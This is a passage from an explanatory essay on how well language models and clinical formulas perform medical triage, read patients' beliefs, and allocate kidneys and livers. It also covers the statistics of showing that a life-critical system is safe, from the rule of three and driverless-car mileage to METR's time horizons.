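OpenAI disputed the study's relevance. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which it can ask follow-up questions, not for giving a single recommendation from a single message. Ramaswamy and colleagues had told it to use only the information in the message, to choose one letter from A to D, and to answer even if it would normally ask a question first. When reviewers raised a similar criticism, the researchers replied that their vignettes were easier than real cases because they were complete and well organised. They argued that a chatbot that fails with clear information is unlikely to do better with a confused account.

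Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the answer format matters. In their first study, they wrote their own version of the asthma case and gave it to five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 25 times in each format. When asked to answer with a letter, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department only four times and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. When they could answer in sentences, both recommended emergency care every time. Anthropic's two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

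This seemed to support OpenAI's objection, but a second study complicated it. The researchers gave the 60 original vignettes to six models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They also had an LLM rewrite each vignette as a patient might put it, without adding or removing facts, and a doctor checked the rewrites.

| How the case was described | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
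|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | One letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| As a patient might put it | Sentences | 78.7% | 50% |
| As a patient might put it | One letter | 84.4% | 21% |

The models now scored worse when they answered freely. But all the free answers that counted as under-triage told the patient to get care the same day. The scale had no same-day level, so GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers also used to convert the answers into letters, put them under "within 24–48 hours". Many answers also told the patient to go to the emergency department if some further sign appeared, which a single letter cannot record.

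The study comes closest to repeating Ramaswamy and colleagues' test on newer models, and it suggests that 52% is not a stable error rate for such systems. On the basic vignettes, without the added details, ChatGPT Health had scored 80%, about the same as the six models. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in Australia, so they haven't shown that its errors came from the format. A doctor who reviewed 15 of the most disputed responses would have chosen a level within the original study's accepted range for only six, so the right answers were also less certain than they looked.

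The format may also hide danger. Advice to see someone the same day could be adequate for a patient with mild ketoacidosis who reaches a clinic within an hour, but fatal for someone with asthma who reads it at nine in the evening and waits for the clinic to open in the morning. Advice to go to hospital if breathing gets worse depends on the patient noticing the change, judging it correctly and acting on it, which a test of the model's written answers cannot measure.

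### Ordinary people with a chatbot

More than 40 million people consult ChatGPT about health every day, according to OpenAI figures cited in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). In *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (February 2026), Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, and his colleagues at Oxford tested what happens when members of the public use a chatbot for medical advice.

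Researchers recruited 1,298 people in the UK and asked them to imagine being in one of ten medical situations, such as having a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three LLMs from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home.

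When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. The models alone chose the right level of care in only 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, again no better than the control group.

Some information never reached the model, because participants had to decide which parts of the scenario to type and often left out details that mattered. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations. Even more was lost when people read the replies, because they often failed to pick out the right condition from the several the model had suggested. In 100 scenarios, a model working alone would name a relevant condition about 95 times, a model talking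 to a user would mention one about 70 times, and the user would report one fewer than 35 times.

Both the users and the models made mistakes. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* notes that the models sometimes focused too narrowly on a single term or gave different advice for similar symptoms. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in much the same way, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

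These results weaken OpenAI's argument that a conversation would correct the errors in a single exchange. Bean's participants could write as many messages as they liked and the models could ask them questions, yet the results were far worse than when the models read the scenario directly. Later models may ask better questions, since training a model to ask for missing information seems quite feasible. The figures for GPT-4o are weak evidence of how well the models of autumn 2026 would do this, and a stronger exam result is not evidence that they would do it well.

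Bean and his colleagues checked whether tests without human participants would have revealed the problem. They gave the models exam questions on the same subjects, and the scores were usually far higher than the users' results. They also had LLMs play the patients, but these simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their results on each scenario poorly predicted people's results. An LLM that plays a patient tends to state the relevant facts clearly, because it doesn't get distracted or leave out details that seem trivial. Both tests lacked construct validity as measures of how much a chatbot helps the public.

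*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the work done before such a test the "preformulation gap". Somebody has already turned a worried person's experience into a medical question before the model receives the vignette. Doctors spend much of a consultation doing this. This gap also explains most of the difference between the Boston and Oxford studies. In Boston, nurses and doctors had collected and written down the facts, and other doctors judged the model's list. In Oxford, people without medical training had to do both jobs themselves.

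### Consultations and clinics

A system designed for consultations might avoid part of the problem by leading the conversation. Google built AMIE, an LLM-based system, to take a patient's history and reach a diagnosis. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu et al., 2025) reports a randomised comparison of AMIE with 20 primary care doctors. Actors played the patients in 159 scenarios and exchanged typed messages with AMIE or a doctor, without knowing which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. Specialist doctors who assessed the consultations rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors preferred it on 25 of 26, including some on empathy.

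This shows that an LLM can obtain the facts it needs by asking for them, at least from a cooperative person. That makes it unlikely that the Oxford participants failed because LLMs cannot conduct a conversation. But trained actors know their part and answer questions about it consistently. Typing also put the doctors at a disadvantage, since they normally see and hear their patients. And the trial scored AMIE's diagnoses, whereas Bean and his colleagues scored what people understood and decided. AMIE could correctly diagnose a heart attack without convincing a real patient to call an ambulance.

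Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, gave an LLM to its clinicians instead of its patients. The system, AI Consult, runs inside the electronic record and checks the clinician's notes and decisions during the visit. It shows a green, yellow or red signal, where red means that it has found a possible error serious enough for the clinician to look at before going on. The clinician still makes the decision. This arrangement avoids both of the losses in the Oxford study, because a trained person collects the facts and interprets the advice.

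In 2025 Penda and OpenAI reported on 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the tool and others did not. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. The clinics had to train and encourage staff to use the tool, so another clinic might not get the same benefit by simply installing it.

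This is the only one of these studies in which an LLM's advice could affect real patients' care. OpenAI supplied the model and helped run the study, so an independent repeat would be useful. The reviewing doctors judged visits from the written records, and the tool prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. When the clinics later contacted patients, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

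### What the studies can show about survival

None of these studies shows that an LLM saves lives or causes deaths. In the Boston experiment, o1 read the records after the patients had been treated, so it could not affect their care. It identified nine more illnesses at triage than the first doctor. Whether that would have saved anyone depends on what the illnesses were and how quickly the patients needed treatment. An hour's delay may kill a patient with meningitis, but it makes no difference with many other illnesses. By admission, when more information was available, the first doctor had identified almost as many illnesses as o1. To find out whether o1's earlier diagnoses help patients, a hospital would have to show the model's list to doctors treating some patients and not others, and compare the patients' outcomes.

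Vignettes can reveal a dangerous error before it hurts anyone, as the asthma case did. A developer could use that case to look for similar errors in other illnesses that get worse over several hours. But the share of vignettes that a chatbot gets wrong is not an estimate of how many of its users will die, which also depends on how many people with such illnesses consult it, whether they follow its advice and what they would have done without it. One of the journal's reviewers argued that people in a real emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than to ask a chatbot. This may be true of someone who suddenly cannot breathe, but it is less likely to be true of someone who has been wheezing all day and wonders whether it is serious.

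The Oxford experiment comes closer to this problem because it compared the decisions of people who had a chatbot with those of people who did not. But its participants were healthy and read about symptoms they did not feel. A person in real pain might ask more questions, or might be too frightened to take in the answers. Real symptoms also change during the day, and family members may urge the patient to go to hospital regardless of the chatbot's advice. The experiment cannot show which of these effects would be stronger, and nobody's survival depended on the participants' choices.

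The Penda study followed real patients, but deaths are rare in primary care. If one visit in 5,000 led to an avoidable death, the study's 39,849 visits would include about eight such deaths, or about four in each of two equal groups. If AI Consult prevented half of the deaths in its group, two patients would die with the tool and four without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. The trial of the heart-rate display could detect an effect on survival because about one in ten of the premature infants died under standard monitoring.

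## Can AI read people and weigh one life against another?

To decide whom to see next, a triage nurse needs social and moral judgement as well as medical knowledge. She uses social judgement to realise that an old man who doesn't want to be any trouble is in severe pain. If he and another patient both need the one free bed, she uses moral judgement to decide whose claim is stronger. A person can have either ability without the other. A confidence trickster reads people well but treats them badly, while a scrupulously fair official may miss every hint. A machine that does well at one may likewise do badly at the other.

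### Stories about false beliefs

Psychologists call the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend "theory of mind". Their standard test, which dates from the 1980s, is a story about a false belief. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. Children are asked where Sally will look for it when she comes back. A child who answers "in the basket" has kept track of what Sally believes, rather than just reporting where the marble is, and most children can do this from about the age of four.

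In 2024 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of newly written tasks of this kind, about as many as six-year-olds do. He counted a task as solved only if the model also gave the right answers when he changed the story so that the character's belief was true. This guards against crediting a model for repeating the famous answer to a familiar plot, as early versions of ChatGPT did with the glass-door version of the Monty Hall problem.

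Models also do well on tests for adults. In 2025 Katja Schlegel and her colleagues gave six LLMs five standard tests of emotional intelligence. In one question, a man's colleague has stolen his idea and is being praised for it, and the test-taker has to choose the most effective of several reactions. The expected answer is to talk to his superior. The LLMs averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people on whom psychologists first tried the tests.

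The tests were older than the models, so the training text may have included some of the questions. Like the medical vignettes, the questions also state the facts that matter, such as that the colleague stole the idea.

### From a belief to an action

A model can also identify a belief correctly and then fail to use it. *SimpleToM* (2024), by Yuling Gu and her colleagues, showed this by asking several questions about the same short story. In one story, a can of crisps has mould inside, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. GPT-4o nearly always answered that the character in stories like this did not know about the problem. But when asked what the character would do next, such as pay for the crisps or report the mould, it was right only 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. When told what the character had done, such as paying for the crisps, and asked whether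 this was reasonable, it was right 15.3% of the time. It usually called the character's action unreasonable, even though the character could not have seen the problem.

GPT-4o's scores rose sharply, to 93.5% and 94.7%, when the researchers reminded it of its own answer about the character's belief and told it to reason about what she was thinking. It had the information and could reason with it, but often didn't unless told that the belief mattered. Models that reason before they answer may need fewer reminders. But much of the skill in triage is knowing that a patient's belief matters.

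Matthew Riemer and his colleagues drew a similar distinction in a 2025 paper on theory-of-mind benchmarks. They use "literal" theory of mind to mean predicting what someone will do, and "functional" to mean adapting one's own behaviour to that prediction. They had LLMs play repeated games, such as rock, paper, scissors, against partners with very simple strategies. Some models predicted the partner's next move well but often failed to choose the best reply.

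Finding out what someone believes is also a separate step. In a persuasion game that Jared Moore and his colleagues reported in 2025, players chose which facts to reveal in order to get someone to pick a particular proposal. When players were told what the other party knew and wanted, OpenAI's o1-preview did better than people. When players had to find this out themselves, people did about 11% better than o1-preview. All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so the gaps may have changed a good deal. The experiments still show that a high score on stories is poor evidence of how a model will act.

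With a frightened patient, all these steps happen together. Suppose the grey woman says "I'm sure it's nothing" and looks at her husband. The nurse has to notice the look and consider what it could mean. The woman may be afraid of him, embarrassed, or worried about who will collect the children. The nurse might send him to fill in a form so that the woman can answer alone. If the woman starts to cry, the nurse has to change her approach. A written test covers only the second step, interpreting the behaviour, and its right answer doesn't change when someone asks a clumsy question.

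Good replies may also have less effect when people believe a machine wrote them. In 2025, Matan Rubin and his colleagues reported nine experiments in which more than 6,000 participants received sympathetic replies written by an AI. Participants found the replies less empathetic and supportive when they believed an AI, rather than a person, had written them. The actors who preferred Google's AMIE to doctors did not know which they were talking to. A patient who knows they are talking to an AI may be less willing to follow its advice to go to hospital, though others may find it easier to admit something shameful to a machine.

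### Two patients and one kidney

Moral judgement is harder to test because researchers often cannot say which answer is right, but they can compare a machine's choices with people's. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025), a Penn State-led study that appeared at a 2026 conference on fairness in computing, made this comparison for nine LLMs from 2024 and 2025. Each question described two patients and one available kidney, and the instructions said that the patient who did not get it would probably die within a year. Other researchers had already put the same questions to people.

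The first set had 14 pairs of patients, who could differ in age, number of dependants and how much they drank before their diagnosis. Nine pairs differed in only one of these traits. The models mostly agreed with the majority of people in favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers, but several disagreed about dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to prefer the patient with fewer.

The second set tested how the models combined traits. Patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. This gave eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. The 289 people in the comparison generally put age first, but they might choose the older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had skin cancer in remission. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of the other traits. Gemini 2.0 Flash and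 Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker.

A model that behaves like this follows a strict ranking of traits, in which no advantage in the second trait can make up for a difference in the first. Most people would find this hard to defend when the difference in the first trait is small. For example, the model would give a kidney to a 40-year-old with a month to live over a 41-year-old who might live for decades.

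However, the trait a model put first was not always stable. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking first when they could see their earlier answers, but age first when they answered each question separately. Gemini 2.0 Flash stopped putting drinking strictly first when the researchers changed the setting that controls how random its answers are. It is therefore doubtful that these models held anything as firm as a moral principle. A hospital could unintentionally change who gets the kidney by changing a software setting.

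The researchers then added a third option, flipping a coin. People used it across most of the scenarios, but the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models, though still much less than people. Rewording the option as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

*Who Gets The Kidney?* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that the people in these studies had no specified medical training. This matters less than it would in a test of diagnosis, because doctors have no special authority on whether a parent deserves a kidney more than someone without children. But transplant doctors know facts that affect the choice, such as how much a patient's drinking reduces the chance of success, and they have faced the relatives of patients who lost out. The comparison shows that the models differed from members of the public,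 mostly in Western countries, but not whether they differed from transplant doctors.

### Is hesitation a merit?

ETV Bharat quotes Hosseini as suggesting that people may express indecision to avoid responsibility for the outcome. If so, their indecision is hardly a virtue. A nurse who can't decide between two patients while both get worse is failing at her job. A donated kidney is usable for only a day or two, and if everyone declines to choose, neither patient gets it.

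Flipping a coin is still a way of choosing, since somebody gets the kidney. When two claims are equal, a lottery gives each patient the same chance, and nobody has to invent a reason to prefer one. Hesitation can also be useful if it makes someone look for more information or ask a colleague, but it does harm when there is no time for either.

The models' decisiveness would matter most if many hospitals used the same model. Suppose there is one kidney for each of 1,000 pairs of nearly tied patients, and 60% of doctors would favour the first kind of patient in each pair. The second kind would get about 400 kidneys if different doctors decided, about 500 if a coin toss decided, and none if a single model always picked the patient most doctors favour. In the first 14 scenarios, 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% for the models in the published comparison.

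That contrast comes partly from the design, because the researchers compared many different people with one model asked many times. A single doctor might also give the same answer to the same question every time. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would use a model this way, asking one system again and again. That is a fair point about the effect of using a model, but it doesn't show that the model is more rigid than any particular doctor.

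Newer models have given almost the opposite result. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 LLMs, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on which of two patients should get a kidney. The patients had the same prospects and were identical except that one used to smoke, drink heavily or abuse drugs. The models chose at random in 82.6% of the trials, while 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the patient who had never had the bad habit. When the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation, the models' figure fell to 64%.

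The main explanation seems to be that the questions differed. In the earlier study, the patients differed in ways that might affect how much good the kidney would do. A heavy drinker, for example, might damage the new one. In the later study, the patients differed only in whether they were to blame. The models, like people, rated the patient as responsible for the habit, but they rated deciding on that basis as more unfair, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale against 3.9 for people. Many ethicists would agree with the models' rating. So a machine's answer can differ from most people's and still be supported by a respectable moral reason, even if the machine didn't use that reason to reach it.

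The models were also much more lenient when the patient could not have known about the risk, but this barely affected people's answers. Hosseini and colleagues regard the models' behaviour as a stable commitment to fairness. They found that the models usually mentioned the patient's responsibility in their written reasoning before setting it aside. But written reasoning does not always show how a model reached its answer, and developers may have trained the models to avoid anything that looks like discrimination.

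### Does moral knowledge need a life among people?

Some philosophers would say that no score in these experiments could show moral judgement. DeVita, in *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?*, argues that every high-stakes decision has a factual side and a moral side. The factual side includes a patient's diagnosis and test results, and the moral side concerns how people should treat the patient and what they owe him. Deciding well requires letting each side inform the other. DeVita thinks we learn to do this by living among other people, seeing how our actions affect them and developing empathy. A machine has no such relationships, so it cannot gain the knowledge that comes from them.

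DeVita's main example is an emergency department after a large road accident, with more victims than staff. Doctors move back and forth between the facts and the moral claims, and revise their judgements as patients get worse and more arrive. He argues that this mixture is too complex to compute.

The philosophers Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua Skorburg are more optimistic, and DeVita describes and rejects their view. They propose asking many people which features of a case matter morally. For kidney allocation, these might include medical compatibility, age and time on the waiting list, but not race or religion. Developers would remove the effects of known biases from the answers and train a system on the rest. The system could then predict what people would decide if they were well informed and impartial. Because it would learn from the judgements of people who have had relationships,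 it would not need to have had any itself.

The kidney studies are a small test of this reply. Dickerson and colleagues had 40 decisions from each of 132 people. They fitted two simple statistical models to 20 of each person's decisions and used them to predict the other 20. The models were right 77% and 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. LLMs given the same 20 examples in their instructions were right between 51% and 64% of the time. But further training on 3,960 decisions from the whole group raised one small LLM's accuracy from 58% to 77% on decisions it had not seen.

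These results count against the claim that predicting moral choices requires having lived a human life. A formula predicted people's choices from their previous choices and three facts about each patient, much as Goldberg's formulas had imitated clinical psychologists. But nobody compared its predictions for the 132 people with those of a friend or colleague, so the study doesn't show that a system would predict better than an individual person.

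The cases were also far simpler than those in a crowded emergency department. People had already decided that age, drinking and dependants were the facts to record, just as doctors had chosen what to look for in the Hodgkin's biopsies. Even on these simpler cases, the trained LLMs did badly at predicting hesitation. They missed more than three-quarters of the cases in which people wanted to flip a coin, and when they predicted a coin flip, the person had made a choice more than 60% of the time.

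DeVita has two better objections. The first is that the majority's choice may be wrong. If developers trained the newer models to match the public, the models would learn to pass over former smokers whose prospects were as good as anyone's. The second is that people disagree about how much each feature should count, and a larger survey would measure the disagreement without settling it. Both objections apply to human decision-makers too. A transplant committee also has to choose whose values to follow, and its members' life experience doesn't make them agree.

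DeVita also points to cases in which chatbots allegedly encouraged suicide or murder, and concludes that chatbots cannot respond to what matters morally when the stakes are high. These are grave failures, but he himself calls them rare, and some doctors have also done terrible things to patients. We need to know how often chatbots and doctors go wrong in similar situations.

### Reckoning and judgement

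In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished reckoning from judgement. Reckoning is the calculation and pattern-matching that computers are very good at. Judgement is careful thought by someone committed to getting things right about the world and acting responsibly in it. Someone with judgement knows that her records and measurements are about real people, and that the people are what matter if the records turn out to be wrong. Cantwell Smith thought that no existing AI system had judgement and that no known method would produce it, though he did not claim that only human beings could ever have it.

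The pneumonia model that linked asthma to a lower risk of death is a good example of reckoning. It fitted the hospital's records correctly, but a doctor who cared whether patients lived would have asked why asthma appeared to protect them.

On this view, a system that accurately predicts human judgements is still reckoning, because it is answerable to the data and not to the patient. This is a strong reply to Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg if the difference affects behaviour. It would when the data are misleading or the situation is new, since only someone concerned with the patient would have a reason to question the data. Researchers could test for this by planting errors like the asthma pattern in patients' records and counting how often doctors and models detected them. If a future model detected them as often as good doctors do, a hospital would have little reason to care whether it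 was "really" judging.

### Decisions that should not go to machines

Joseph Weizenbaum argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that there are tasks we ought not to give computers even if they can do them. He was a computer scientist at MIT who in the 1960s wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was dismayed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. The tasks he had in mind included those that call for respect, understanding or love between people, and he used judges and psychiatrists as examples. He conceded that a computer might reach the correct decision, but argued that it would do so on grounds that no human being should accept.

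Better predictions therefore cannot refute him. Someone could accept that a system would choose between two patients exactly as a wise doctor would and still believe that a dying patient is owed a decision by a person, who can understand what it means to die and can be held accountable. Someone else could think that machines are poor at moral judgement today but have no objection to using better ones. Many arguments about AI in hospitals make no progress because one side is talking about ability and the other about who should be allowed to decide.

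Public opinion provides some evidence about the second question. *Position* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 150 Americans chose among three equally accurate kinds of AI. The first reasoned like a thoughtful person and could explain itself, the second could explain itself but reasoned in an unfamiliar way, and the third could not explain itself. A majority preferred the first for medical allocation, bail and military targeting, though many had no preference about which kind forecast the weather. People evidently care about how a machine reaches high-stakes decisions as well as how often it is right. However, the survey was small, described the first kind of AI in flattering terms, and did not cover whether a machine should decide at all.

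Weizenbaum's position also has drawbacks. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gives three reasons for leaving some moral decisions to computers. A decision may have to be made too quickly for a person, each decision may be too small to be worth a person's time, or it may be tied to a calculation that nobody could do. The paper's example of the third is kidney exchange. A man wants to give his wife a kidney but is incompatible with her, so he gives it to a stranger whose own partner gives one to his wife. With hundreds of such couples, a person could not compare all the possible combinations of swaps. If a committee chose the swaps by hand, fewer patients would get kidneys.

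Freedman and colleagues surveyed people about which patients should have priority and used the answers only to break ties between combinations that produced the same number of transplants. People set the priorities, and the computer searches for the combination that best meets them.

### Formulas that ration livers

Formulas have influenced who gets a liver for more than 20 years. Before 2002, American hospitals ranked patients partly by waiting time, by doctors' gradings of symptoms such as confusion, and by whether the patient was in intensive care. A doctor could therefore move a patient up the list by admitting him to intensive care. The United States then adopted the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD), which predicts the risk of dying within three months without a transplant. The original formula uses three blood tests:

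MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. Bilirubin is a pigment that a healthy liver removes, INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys remove. A patient with a bilirubin of 4, an INR of 2 and a creatinine of 1.5 scores about 23. If his bilirubin doubles, he scores about 26 and moves ahead of patients who are less ill. The formula doesn't include his drinking history, whether he has children or how he treats his doctors.

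It was still biased against women. Muscle produces creatinine, and women have less muscle on average, so a woman could score lower than a man whose kidneys worked just as well. In 2023 the United States adopted a revised version that adds 1.33 points for women and makes several other changes.

MELD gives priority to the sickest patients, even if a transplant would do some of them little good. In 2018 the UK introduced the Transplant Benefit Score for most livers from brain-dead donors. It uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor to predict how much of the next five years the patient would live with the donor's liver and without it. The difference is the score, and the patient with the highest score usually gets the first offer.

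In 2024 Attia and colleagues at the Edinburgh transplant unit calculated how the formula treats patients of different ages. They used the records of 1,808 patients who were ill enough for the waiting list. The older and younger patients were equally ill by the usual measures.

| Median prediction or score, in days | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
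| Survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Both groups' predicted survival with a transplant is close to the five-year maximum of about 1,826 days. A woman of 30 who might live another 40 years with a new liver gets almost the same credit for it as a man of 65 who might live another ten. Nearly all the difference in their scores comes from predicted survival without a transplant, which is much shorter for older patients. Many younger patients had to become extremely ill before they were likely to receive an offer, while some older ones could score highly enough for one before they were ill enough to join the list.

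Attia and colleagues suspect that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data make some of the predictions inaccurate. But the formula would disadvantage younger patients even if every prediction were correct, since it ignores everything after the fifth year. In its defence, deaths on the waiting list fell after its introduction, and death rates became more equal across age groups. The formula may be working well as a way to prevent deaths in the near future. But its stated purpose was to give people as many extra years of life as possible, and five years is much too short for that.

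The people in the kidney studies mostly favoured the younger patient, while the UK's formula tends to favour the older one. People decided how many years the formula should count, and that was a moral decision, although it looked like a technical one. Because the formula was public, the doctors in Edinburgh could work out its effect on patients and argue for a change. Nobody could do the same with a surgeon's private sense of who deserves a liver, or with an LLM that gives most weight to drinking in one conversation and to age in the next.

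## How much evidence shows that a system is safe enough?

Suppose a triage system puts 97% of patients in the right category. This figure is a poor measure of safety because it counts every mistake equally. The other 3% might all be patients with sprained wrists whom the system rated slightly too urgent, or they might include every patient with a torn aorta. A system that scored 94% could easily cause fewer deaths. A hospital needs to know how often the system makes fatal errors, but if these are rare, a test may not include any.

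### What a clean record proves

Imagine that the hospital tries the system on 1,000 past cases and finds no fatal error. The true rate of fatal errors could still be above zero. If that rate is p and the cases are independent, the system gets through one case safely with probability 1 − p, and through n cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians ask how high p could be before a clean record became implausible, which by convention means a chance below 5%. The limit is where

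(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

By the rule of three, after n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The bound p satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule for more than 30 cases and urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of an operation with no complications, or had not yet had a disaster themselves.

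For the triage system, the bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. In a department that sees 100,000 patients a year, the test cannot rule out as many as 300 fatal errors a year, though the real number may be far lower.

Even this makes the test look too informative, because only patients with a life-threatening illness can reveal a fatal under-triage. If only 50 of the 1,000 patients had such an illness, a system that caught all 50 might still miss up to 6% of emergencies. To lower that bound to 1%, the hospital would need 300 emergencies without a miss, which would take about 6,000 cases with the same mix of patients.

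Some statisticians think the rule is too pessimistic because it ignores what people knew before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining the results with that earlier knowledge, and warns that a deliberately cautious bound can backfire when people use it in later decisions. If a hospital buys a defibrillator of a type that has worked millions of times, 50 uses without a failure shouldn't make anyone fear a 6% failure rate. But a new kind of triage system has no such history, and what people know about similar systems, such as ChatGPT Health's advice to the patient with asthma, may be discouraging.

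### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time. By the rule of three, 95% confidence would require 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

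If one person died along the way, the distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes many more miles, about 5 billion by a standard approximation if the cars really cause 20% fewer deaths. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. That is nearly the shortest of these distances, but Waymo covered it by carrying passengers rather than by test-driving alone.

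Developers can learn faster from less serious events. Human driving results in about 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so a car could show that its injury rate is no higher by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury. This helps predict deaths if the car's ratio of deaths to injuries matches that of human drivers, but the ratios may differ. For example, a car that never bumps into anything while parking could still fail to recognise a lorry lying on its side across a motorway.

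### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft have to meet a much higher standard. Engineers commonly require a flight-critical component to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. To show this by testing, they would need about 3 billion such flights without a failure, which would take one computer 3.4 million years. A thousand computers running side by side would need 3,400 years.

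Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, conclude in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical testing cannot establish such low failure rates. They also find that reliability growth models, which predict future failures from how fast testers have been finding and fixing faults, need far too much testing. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical systems, but recognises that it can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

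Aircraft makers therefore rely on other evidence too. They keep critical software simple, trace each line of code to a stated requirement, and sometimes prove mathematically that a program cannot enter a dangerous state. Nobody can yet do this for an LLM, whose behaviour depends on billions of weights that no engineer wrote. Most of the evidence for an LLM's safety has to come from testing, which Butler and Finelli found inadequate.

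Their result rules out much less in a hospital than in a cockpit, because no triage nurse has a fatal error rate close to as low as one in a billion patients. If nurses miss one emergency in 50, a hospital can test a machine on a few hundred emergencies to find out whether it is clearly worse.

### Half the time

A hospital with a triage system can at least count its errors on one task. General-purpose systems do thousands of different tasks, and the best-known attempt to summarise their abilities is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. AI agents, which are models that can use tools and take many steps on their own, then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success on a task from the time people needed to do it. The 50% time horizon is the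 human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

A two-hour horizon therefore measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent can run unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that it doesn't mean the agent has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. Of the tasks that took people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

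Nobody would accept a triage system that was right half the time, so the horizons at higher success rates matter more, and they are much shorter. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes when METR first measured it, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its 80% horizon as 27 minutes. METR publishes no 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If design mistakes made 1% of the tasks impossible, a perfect agent would score 99%.

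### Estimating the horizon at 99%

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to estimate what METR could not measure. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with time measured by how long a person would need. Success then declines like a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon at any success rate p follows from the 50% horizon:

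horizon at p = 50% horizon × ln p ÷ ln 0.5.

This is consistent with a model in which a long task is a series of small steps, and failing any one step fails the whole task because the agent rarely recovers from a mistake.

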